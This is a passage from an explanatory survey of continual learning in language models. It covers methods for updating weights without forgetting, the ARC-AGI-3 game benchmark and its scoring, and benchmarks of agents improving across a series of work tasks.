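Some of the damage may have a narrow cause. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models to see where forgetting happened. The forgetting was concentrated in the numbers the models use to score each possible next word, specifically those for words that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without using any of the original training data.

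Broad new text also does less harm than narrow text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained three families of models on more recent web text, and loss of general ability was not the main problem. The Llama models' main weakness was that they learned little of the new information. Material from one role in one firm is narrow, so the medical example is probably the better guide to the effects of training on it.

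O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested both whether a model retains new facts and whether it can use them. They trained 20 invented facts into Qwen3 4B, one after another. One fact was that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. To test whether the model could use this fact, they asked whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

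After training on all 20 facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. Varied examples helped a lot, but the model still answered more than half the questions wrong, even with so few facts to retain.

Whether the model retained a fact depended much more on how the researchers taught the next ten facts than on how they taught the original one. The model later answered 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly if the next ten were taught with repeated statements, and 44 to 48% if they were taught with varied examples. Varied training seems to do less damage to what is already in the weights.

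Models also retained some information about forgotten facts, but couldn't use it to answer questions. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement itself typically kept 69% of its increase in probability from training.

### Four methods for updating a model after release

In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give one copy of the model a question together with an expert's answer, and another copy only the question. The second copy writes its own answer, and at each word the training algorithm moves its predictions towards those of the first copy. The method thus uses the model's in-context learning to produce the targets for training its weights.

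The method should also cause less forgetting, because the model trains on text it would write anyway. On a task that required choosing the right software tool, the copy of the model that was given the expert's answer solved every problem, compared with 42% without the answer. The copy's predictions differed from the original model's only about half as much as those of a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers.

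Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills separately to Qwen2.5 7B. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six tests of earlier abilities.

| New skill | Score before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Earlier abilities after fine-tuning | Earlier abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
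| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Some losses were larger than average. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

Self-distillation also worked for teaching facts. The researchers took about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen, and expanded them into a set of questions and answers about five times as long. Self-distillation scored 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers scored 80% on both types, and training on the articles alone scored 9% on direct questions and 7% on indirect ones.

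O'Neill and colleagues got a less favourable result. After the versions of self-distillation that train on the model's own answers, their model retained 27 to 31% of earlier facts, compared with 46% after ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. They used a smaller model and taught one fact at a time, and either difference might explain the result. Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from its input. In Shenfeld's chemistry test, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion.

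Sparse memory fine-tuning limits which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each word. When given a new fact, the algorithm counts how often the model uses each slot to process it and compares those counts with the slots' use on ordinary text. It then updates only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact, so the slots used for many other tasks stay unchanged.

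The researchers taught this model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, filling each training batch with paraphrases of one fact. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. Full fine-tuning taught the new facts no better and cut that score by 89%, while LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%. These percentages are relative to a low starting score, so the absolute drops were small. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 out of 1 when training was too gentle to teach it much. The original method also needs a model with memory slots built in. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added them to existing models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

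In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications, and the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on that list. The copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers, so the model gradually learns what kind of list makes good training data.

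Qwen2.5 7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. Adding implications of the passage that the model had written itself raised the score to 39.7%, and first training the model to write them raised it to 47.0%. This was slightly better than the score with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. On a set of visual puzzles, the success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because a small model could solve them with the right training.

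When Zweiger and colleagues' model learned one passage after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. They hadn't trained it to avoid forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) builds on their work by accounting for forgetting in the reward and letting the model choose which parts of itself to update.

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it is reading. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on the text it has just read, which changes some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Other weights in those layers stay fixed to protect older knowledge. The developers choose the starting weights by training the model to predict well after such updates. In a toy version,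 the updates barely helped without this preparation.

With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted the next word slightly better than one that could look back at the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a pass-key hidden in the text only 6% of the time, against 99% for the model with full access. A model that could look back only as far and had no weight updates found it 7% of the time, so the updates had captured something about the text in general but not this kind of detail. In these experiments the learning lasted for only one text, because the model went back to its starting weights before the next.

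### The "continual learning overhang"

Some people think methods like these are close to practical use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from around the start of 2026, argues that models already have two superhuman memories, one in their weights and one in their input, but no way to move information from the input into the weights. If recent research can provide a way, and the methods work at larger scale, AI systems could improve suddenly. The "overhang" is the gap between what existing parts could do together and what current systems do.

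The essay relies mainly on two designs from Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network that updates itself when the input is surprising. Hope extends the idea to most of the model, with some parts changing quickly and others slowly. In one test, a modified Llama model learned Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. Learning Kalamang normally ruined the model's Manchu, but with memory that updated at three different speeds, it kept nearly all of its Manchu.

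These experiments are small in size and duration.

| Method | Largest model tested | Longest sequence of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | 14 billion parameters | 3 skills |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning (original version) | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts |
| Self-adapting models | 7 billion | a series of short passages |
| Test-time training | 3 billion | one text of 128,000 tokens |
| Titans | 760 million | one long input |
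| Hope | 8 billion | 2 languages |

Patel estimates that frontier models have 5 trillion parameters, more than 350 times as many as the largest model in the table. The table therefore doesn't show how well the methods work at that scale. They might still work well, because self-distillation improved with size and frontier models are much better at in-context learning than a 14-billion-parameter model.

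The short sequences are a more serious weakness, because small losses can build up. Suppose a system updates its weights every working day, or about 250 times a year, and loses 1% of its earlier skill each time. After a year it would have 0.99^250, or about 8%, of that skill left. To keep 90%, it could lose only about 0.04% per update. In Shenfeld's experiments, learning one skill with self-distillation lowered the average for earlier abilities by between 0.15 and 1.5%. A day's update would be smaller than a whole new skill, and losses might level off or rehearsal might repair them, but a sequence of three skills is too short to test either possibility. *CRAFT* (2026) tested up to 15 tasks and reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

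The amount of computing required is probably a smaller obstacle. Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but each of Shenfeld's runs needed only one graphics processor. Self-adapting models need more computing because testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a training round with 250 sets would take two to three hours if run one at a time.

Running the updated models could cost more than training them. Providers save money by serving many customers from one set of weights, and they would lose much of that saving if each customer had separate weights. The overhang essay accepts this and predicts that the first uses will be updates that many users share. It argues that separate weights for one company could still be worth the cost, since companies already pay over $200,000 for a single senior engineer. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main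 drawback of updating weights is losing certification. Safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights puts all their results in doubt.

Cursor shows that a commercial product can be updated frequently when every user gets the same new version. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short essay, argues that this approach could produce very strong coding agents but not fully automate jobs. Training on collected work improves a model's general understanding, but the model still doesn't keep track of what has happened in a particular workplace.

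A commenter on the overhang essay raises a different problem: models have little suitable data for learning how to learn. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over months. Another commenter replies that deployment would supply such experience. That seems right for the content of a job, but a model might still need earlier practice at deciding what to learn from the experience.

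The experiments make the overhang plausible, but they don't show that it exists. Several methods now teach small models new material with little immediate forgetting, which ordinary fine-tuning often fails to do. Nobody has shown that any of these methods keeps working over months of updates to a frontier model.

### What these tasks leave out of a real job

In nearly all these experiments, someone other than the model decides what it should learn and supplies the right answers. Shenfeld's medical training used about 20,000 examples, and Zweiger's method needs a set of questions for every passage the model practises on. A new employee, by contrast, has to notice which of the day's remarks matter, and may not find out for months whether a decision was good. Shenfeld and colleagues leave to future work the problem of learning from poor demonstrations and ordinary conversations.

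The experiments also count any loss of an old answer as a failure, but at work some old answers become wrong. When a firm renames its database tables, a good employee stops using the old names and retains everything else they know. A method that protects all earlier knowledge equally could make it harder for a model to drop the old names.

Most tests of learning one thing after another use facts, which are also the easiest thing to save in notes outside the model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution for tasks like theirs. They hope weight updates will eventually let an agent become a better programmer by learning from its own mistakes, where it is much less clear what to look up. They haven't tested this yet.

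## Learning unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 test

A test of how fast a system learns has to use tasks the system hasn't already practised. François Chollet gave the reason in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" any level of skill at a chosen task, and the skill then reveals little about the system's own ability to generalise. In simplified form, his measure of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is:

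intelligence = average over tasks of w × G / (P + E)

G is the difficulty of generalising, or how much of the solution goes beyond what the task's training material shows. P is the part of the solution the system knew before it started, and E is the relevant information it took in while learning. The weight w reflects how much the tester values skill at the task.

On a task with G = 0.6 and w = 1, a system that starts with P = 0.1 and learns the task with E = 0.1 scores 0.6/0.2 = 3. If it had needed E = 0.5 to reach the same skill, it would have scored 1. It would also have scored 1 with P = 0.5 and E = 0.1, because the formula divides by the sum of knowledge from earlier training (P) and experience (E).

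Chollet defines these quantities using the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. Nobody can therefore calculate P for a frontier model, but the formula is still useful for designing tests, because a tester can choose tasks on which earlier knowledge should help very little. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that this kind of efficiency covers everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. That narrower claim is enough for judging how a system will cope with unfamiliar work.

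### Games without instructions

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, used puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This test uses 135 small video games instead, and the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. Quick reactions don't help because nothing changes between turns.

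Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, while later ones combine rules from earlier levels. One game starts as a maze, then adds guards to fight and moving patrols. The designers required that random play almost never solve any level after the first.

The designers also tried to remove the benefit of knowing other games. The screen shows no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". A player needs only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. People lose much of their usual advantage under such conditions, as the disguised platform game of 2018 showed.

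ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

### What "human level" means here

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30.

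ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. Most individuals would do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which total 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who got stuck aren't counted, so on a hard level the baseline describes the more successful players. Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, which depended too much on luck.

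If h is this human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took, the technical report gives the level's score as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the baseline for the fourth level of a game is 20 actions. An AI that finishes in 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that finishes in 40 scores 25%. The test stops the AI at 100 actions, five times the baseline, when finishing would earn only 4%. Scores are capped so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the results, and an AI that finishes in ten actions reaches the cap. The printed formula squares the capped ratio, which allows a maximum of 132%, but the report's text gives 115%.

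Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so a score of 64% on level four adds 64% × 4/15, or about 17 percentage points, to the game's score. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Finishing only the first four of five levels earns at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions the AI used. The overall score is the average across games.

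Because of the squaring, different kinds of performance can produce the same score. A system that finished every level using 1.8 times as many actions as people would score about 30%, the same as a system that matched people on 30% of the games and failed completely on the rest.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The table shows leading models' later scores on the semi-private games. The "standard" harness gives every model the same minimal software, while the "provider adapter" lets a model use its developer's own features for managing memory.

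| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The dates and most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. *Results* doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% score, but it was presumably an adapter, since the model's standard score was 81.2%.

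ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model was tested at only one reasoning setting because the testing window was short, so 30.2% may not have been its best score. The most widely repeated comparison for Astra was also misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise from Sol's 7.8% eight weeks earlier.

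Smaller models haven't kept up. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, respectively. Evidently, a model that is good at inferring a rule from given examples isn't necessarily good at discovering rules by acting.

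### How Astra plays

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra quickly turns what it sees into a compact set of symbols and rules. In one game, the player has to lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the other numbers are lengths. It also recorded which point on the screen operated each control. Four of the 11 people who tried this game finished it.

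In another game, one line of notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Notes like these let a model predict the result of a move before making it, and use a wrong prediction to identify which rule needs correcting. In July, Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra, including equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser.

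With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because an AI might need far more exploration than a person to solve a game. Systems that search by brute force still do, but frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

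In a separate test with a more elaborate harness, Astra could write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter or notepad.

### Why the harness matters so much

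In the standard harness, a model replies with its next action and any notes for later turns. The reply carries over to the next turn without the model's hidden reasoning, so the model may have to work out the same rule again after every move if it didn't write the rule down. OpenAI's adapter keeps the hidden reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, the adapter summarises the older part (called compaction), whereas simpler software would cut it off.

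Switching to the adapter raised Astra's score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. On the combinations of game and setting solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had pointed to the same problem in July. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. OpenAI probably measured this on the public games, where Sol had scored 13.3%, because that rise matches the "tripled" in the title. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* instead compares the 38.3% with Sol's official 7.8%, which would be a fivefold rise. The public games are easier than the hidden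 ones, on which Opus 5 scored 30.2%, so if OpenAI did use them, the result doesn't show that Sol was ahead of Opus 5.

Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the model also mattered. Sol, a weaker model with similar memory features, reached only 38.3% in July, probably on easier games than Astra's. TNW's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the score to the harness and not the model.

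Which harness gives the fairer comparison depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is also the same for all developers. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers general features fair if they are available to every customer, but not software built for this test or containing knowledge of its format. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems closer to equal conditions, because the participants had no notepad but didn't forget their own reasoning after every move. An employer would also normally leave a system's memory features on. The standard result is still informative because it shows how well a model chooses what to write down, which an agent at work has to do whenever a task lasts longer than its session.

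Results are harder to interpret when a model uses a harness, or surrounding software, built specially for the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8, with the stronger Fable 5 replaying any game that scored below 80, reached 99% on the public set. The weights were unchanged, so these models could already reason well enough to play the games, but people had supplied the strategy of writing down the rules and testing them. Such help may also be unreliable. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it.

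### Few actions, a lot of computing

The score counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, tool use or planning, however much computing they take. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

More reasoning didn't always raise the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. A likely explanation is that a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money.

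Uncounted reasoning raises the same difficulty as EfficientZero's simulated Atari games, because a player with a good model of the rules can try hundreds of moves in its head (or in code) and make only the best one. For many jobs, though, real actions seem the better unit to count, because a bad email to a client or a ruined batch of parts does harm that private calculation does not, and an employer may gladly pay for more computing to avoid it.

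The human baseline probably understates how efficiently people can play. ARC Prize paid participants for finishing games in limited time, with no bonus for using few actions, so it often made sense to press keys to see what happened. Participants might have thought longer and used fewer actions if they had been paid to do so. This weakens the claim that Astra learns the rules from less experience than people need. It has less effect on the comparison of completion rates, because Astra finished nearly all the hidden games, while people finished fewer than half their attempts at easier ones.

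### Did the models practise on similar games?

Unlike Chollet's formula, the ARC-AGI-3 score does not account for prior knowledge. The test relies on the games being new. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few actions because it had already practised finding rules of this kind.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the older grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate millions of new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The report's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show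 how much they raised its score.

There is no comparable evidence about Astra for the new games. ARC Prize's post on the result doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. Developers had the material to try, since the public games had been available for months and people and programs had played them more than a million times by May.

A system built for these games can do well on hidden ones. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 round of the annual competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. That is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore isn't enough to show that a system learns quickly in general, because it can also come from preparation for this kind of game.

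Preparation probably doesn't explain everything. ARC Prize made the hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones. It also compared new games with each other by testing whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Memorised solutions would be little use on games different enough to pass this check. Even a heavily trained model would have to discover the rules of each hidden game in a few dozen moves, which is real but narrow learning. It is unclear how much of this ability would carry over to tasks that look nothing like a coloured grid.

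### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", and accepts that the model has passed the test. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said at launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that. The result does count against one judgement in ARC Prize's technical report, which in April described reasoning models as tied to subjects they already had good knowledge of, with highly efficient adaptation still well out of reach. Unless Astra had practised on similar games, it adapted very efficiently five months later to games that nobody had explained to it.

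*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in May 2026, argues that the games isolate demands that real tasks also make, such as coping with novelty and ambiguity, planning and adapting. This claim is plausible for the first hour with unfamiliar software, when a worker also presses buttons to find out what they do. It is less convincing for a whole job, and Astra's scores on tests of professional work were mixed.

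The games have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each has a definite end, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. Feedback at work is often much slower, and a salesperson can do everything right and still lose the customer. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and that test will require new ideas.

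The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. Even with the adapter, a model needs to retain what it has learned only until the game ends. A person who played nine games in a session could get better at the genre along the way, but the test gives no credit for improving from one game to the next.

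## Learning across a series of work tasks

Much of learning a job consists of improving from one task to the next. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure this by giving an agent a series of related work tasks and checking whether doing the earlier tasks improves its performance on the later ones. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can carry forward only what its harness saves.

### Ways to keep experience without changing the weights

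In the simplest method, the harness keeps the full record of earlier tasks in the model's input, so an agent on question 20 about the product-review database can still see every query it ran for the first 19. However, the input grows with each task, takes more computation to process and eventually reaches the model's limit.

Other methods save less. With a notepad, the model writes notes and sees all of them in every later input. A retrieval system such as Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and shows the model only those that best match the current task, so it can store far more than would fit in one input. A skill library stores procedures, such as the steps for checking a contract clause, which the agent can open when a similar task comes up.

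Coding agents also use compaction to shorten long sessions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, acknowledges that each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over each time its input fills up, and search the earlier inputs for anything the notes left out, such as a test result that seemed unimportant. The feature was experimental at launch in September 2026, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

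### The argument that good notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from early 2026, argues that long inputs and good documentation can provide most of the benefits people want from weight updates. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that are included in every later session, such as "this company prefers German". It also writes detailed documentation, which later sessions can read from disk when relevant.

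The essay gives an example with invented figures. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens and needs 500,000 of them for its current task, which leaves 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, that space would fill in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the memories, compress them and continue the work. The essay describes 10,000 tokens a day as close to a worst case, because most memories could just point to a file. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

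A model loses what it learned in context when a conversation ends, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats this as a problem for weight updates to solve. On the prosaic view, the loss matters little if the model first writes down what was useful. People need to change their brains to remember a job because their working memory is tiny, but a model with a huge context window might not need to change its weights.

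But ten tasks of 500,000 tokens each produce five million tokens of experience a day, and the memories keep only about one token in 500. The model has to choose well what to keep and know when to look up the rest. *Prosaic Continual Learning* admits that this is hard, because the model must guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know. It proposes training models to make these choices with RL, though the author hasn't tested the idea. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use the notes on later tasks, and the reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that models also learned when to ignore their notes.

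Dan Biderman of the company Engram doubts that notes are enough. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Memory and Continual Learning*, he predicts that daily use will soon reach tens of millions of tokens, which would be expensive to store and reread and would confuse models unless there are major breakthroughs. He adds that people return to work the next day with both their notes and a new intuition about where to look.

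The essay partly answers the first objection, since the model would reread only what it needed. It answers the second less fully, accepting that notes give a model information without making it more intelligent, and leaving gains in intelligence to the next model release. Notes might be enough for many office jobs, provided that models can write and use them well, which the benchmarks test.

### How to measure what experience adds

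*Continual Learning Bench*, from June 2026, has six series of 12 to 120 tasks each. Besides answering the database questions, agents fix bugs in two software projects, map the radio channels in use across a band, estimate survival from a fictional disease, forecast a furniture retailer's sales and play poker against opponents with fixed habits. Asawa and colleagues chose tasks with a hidden structure that an agent could discover only by working on them, and two or three experts in each field checked that the structure was realistic and learnable.

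The basic measure is gain, which is a system's stateful score (with its experience of earlier tasks) minus its own stateless score (starting afresh each time). Because the tasks use different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the improvement that was still available:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

On the database task, a correct answer scores the share of the 15 allowed queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero. Suppose an agent averages 0.40 when it starts afresh and 0.55 with experience. If every answer were right, its average would have fallen from 9 queries per question to 6.75. The maximum score is 1.0, so its normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

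The best real system on this task, Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Sonnet 4.6 model, also averaged 0.55 with experience. Without experience, it averaged only 0.205, so its gain was 44%. Much more of its score came from what it learned during the test than the other agent's did.

Dividing by the available improvement can make a small rise from a high starting score look large. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as a gain of 50%, twice as much as the rise from 0.40 to 0.55, although it saves less than one query per question. Normalised gains are therefore best read alongside the raw scores.

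### What the agents gained

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average gain across the six tasks, 25.4%, which means it achieved about a quarter of the improvement available to it. The table compares ways of keeping experience for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested most widely. The ACE system keeps a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each task.

| How the system kept its experience | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.6 |
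|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0 (retrieved memories) | 20.2% | – |
| Developer's coding agent (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| ACE (playbook) | 8.6% | – |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Mem0 matched full history, but no system built to manage memory clearly beat full history. ACE was also by far the most expensive, at $62.80 per run against $18.40 for full history with the same model. The notepad's result is awkward for the prosaic argument, because the notepad comes closest to what the essay proposes and did worse than keeping everything. But these series were short enough for full history to work, and a year in a job would be too long.

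The gain also varies widely between tasks. Applying the formula to Sonnet's scores with full history gives 71% on sales forecasting, 23 to 25% on the database, radio and software tasks, 7% on disease survival and 3% on poker. Without the sales task, the average gain would be about 16%.

In the sales task, the agent sees one shop's sales for the past year and has to forecast demand at all three shops. The retailer discards its older records, so an agent that starts afresh each year has no figures for the other two shops. Part of the gain for an agent that keeps its memory therefore probably comes just from still having data from earlier years. Employers would value that too, but it is different from getting better at forecasting.

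Much of Sonnet's gain on the database task came from avoiding scores of zero on individual questions, which were common without experience and rare with it. Halfway through, the database's owners add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place. A query that worked before the change still runs and returns a plausible but outdated answer.

Experience sometimes made agents worse. With a notepad, Sonnet won 115 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands of poker, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. Agents could also overreact to recent feedback. In one sales run, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales in New York and forecast flat demand for a king-size bed frame for five years. Its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936. A fall that small could easily have had another cause, but the agent responded the next year by forecasting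 growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame.

Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and more expensive model than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% with its full history. This doesn't show that stronger models can be weaker learners. The two models' margins of error, about four points either way, overlap, and Opus wasn't stronger on these tasks to begin with. When both models started afresh, Opus clearly beat Sonnet only on the software task.

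Asawa and colleagues averaged five stateful runs for nearly every system but ran the stateless version of each task only once, so an unusually low score on that one run could inflate the gain. The models they tested are also no longer current. In OpenAI's test of finding particular passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models given their full history may therefore gain more than 25%, although recognising that a passage matters is harder than finding it.

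### Keeping old lessons and absorbing new ones

Conditions in each *Continual Learning Bench* series change at least once, for example when the database changes or the agent faces a new poker opponent. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split the gain into two parts. On the first task after a change, an agent has had no feedback on the new conditions, so any advantage must come from older lessons that still apply. On later tasks, it can also learn from feedback since the change. The two parts, each weighted by its share of the tasks, add up to the total gain.

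Sonnet with a notepad did best at retaining old lessons, while full history and Claude Code did best at absorbing new information. GPT-5.4 with full history retained almost nothing useful across changes, even though the whole record was still in its input. This suggests that its problem was using old information.

In the disease task, for example, one agent had seen the measurements that define most of the 36 patient groups by the fifteenth of 20 studies. The new study lacked those measurements for 28 of the groups. The agent decided that these groups must belong to some other study and gave all 28 the same survival estimates.

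The split rests on few data points. The database changes only once, and an agent has no experience to retain on the first question, so its retention score for that task depends entirely on question 21. The split is reasonable evidence that the two abilities do not always go together, but it is not enough to rank systems reliably.

### Five assignments in the same job

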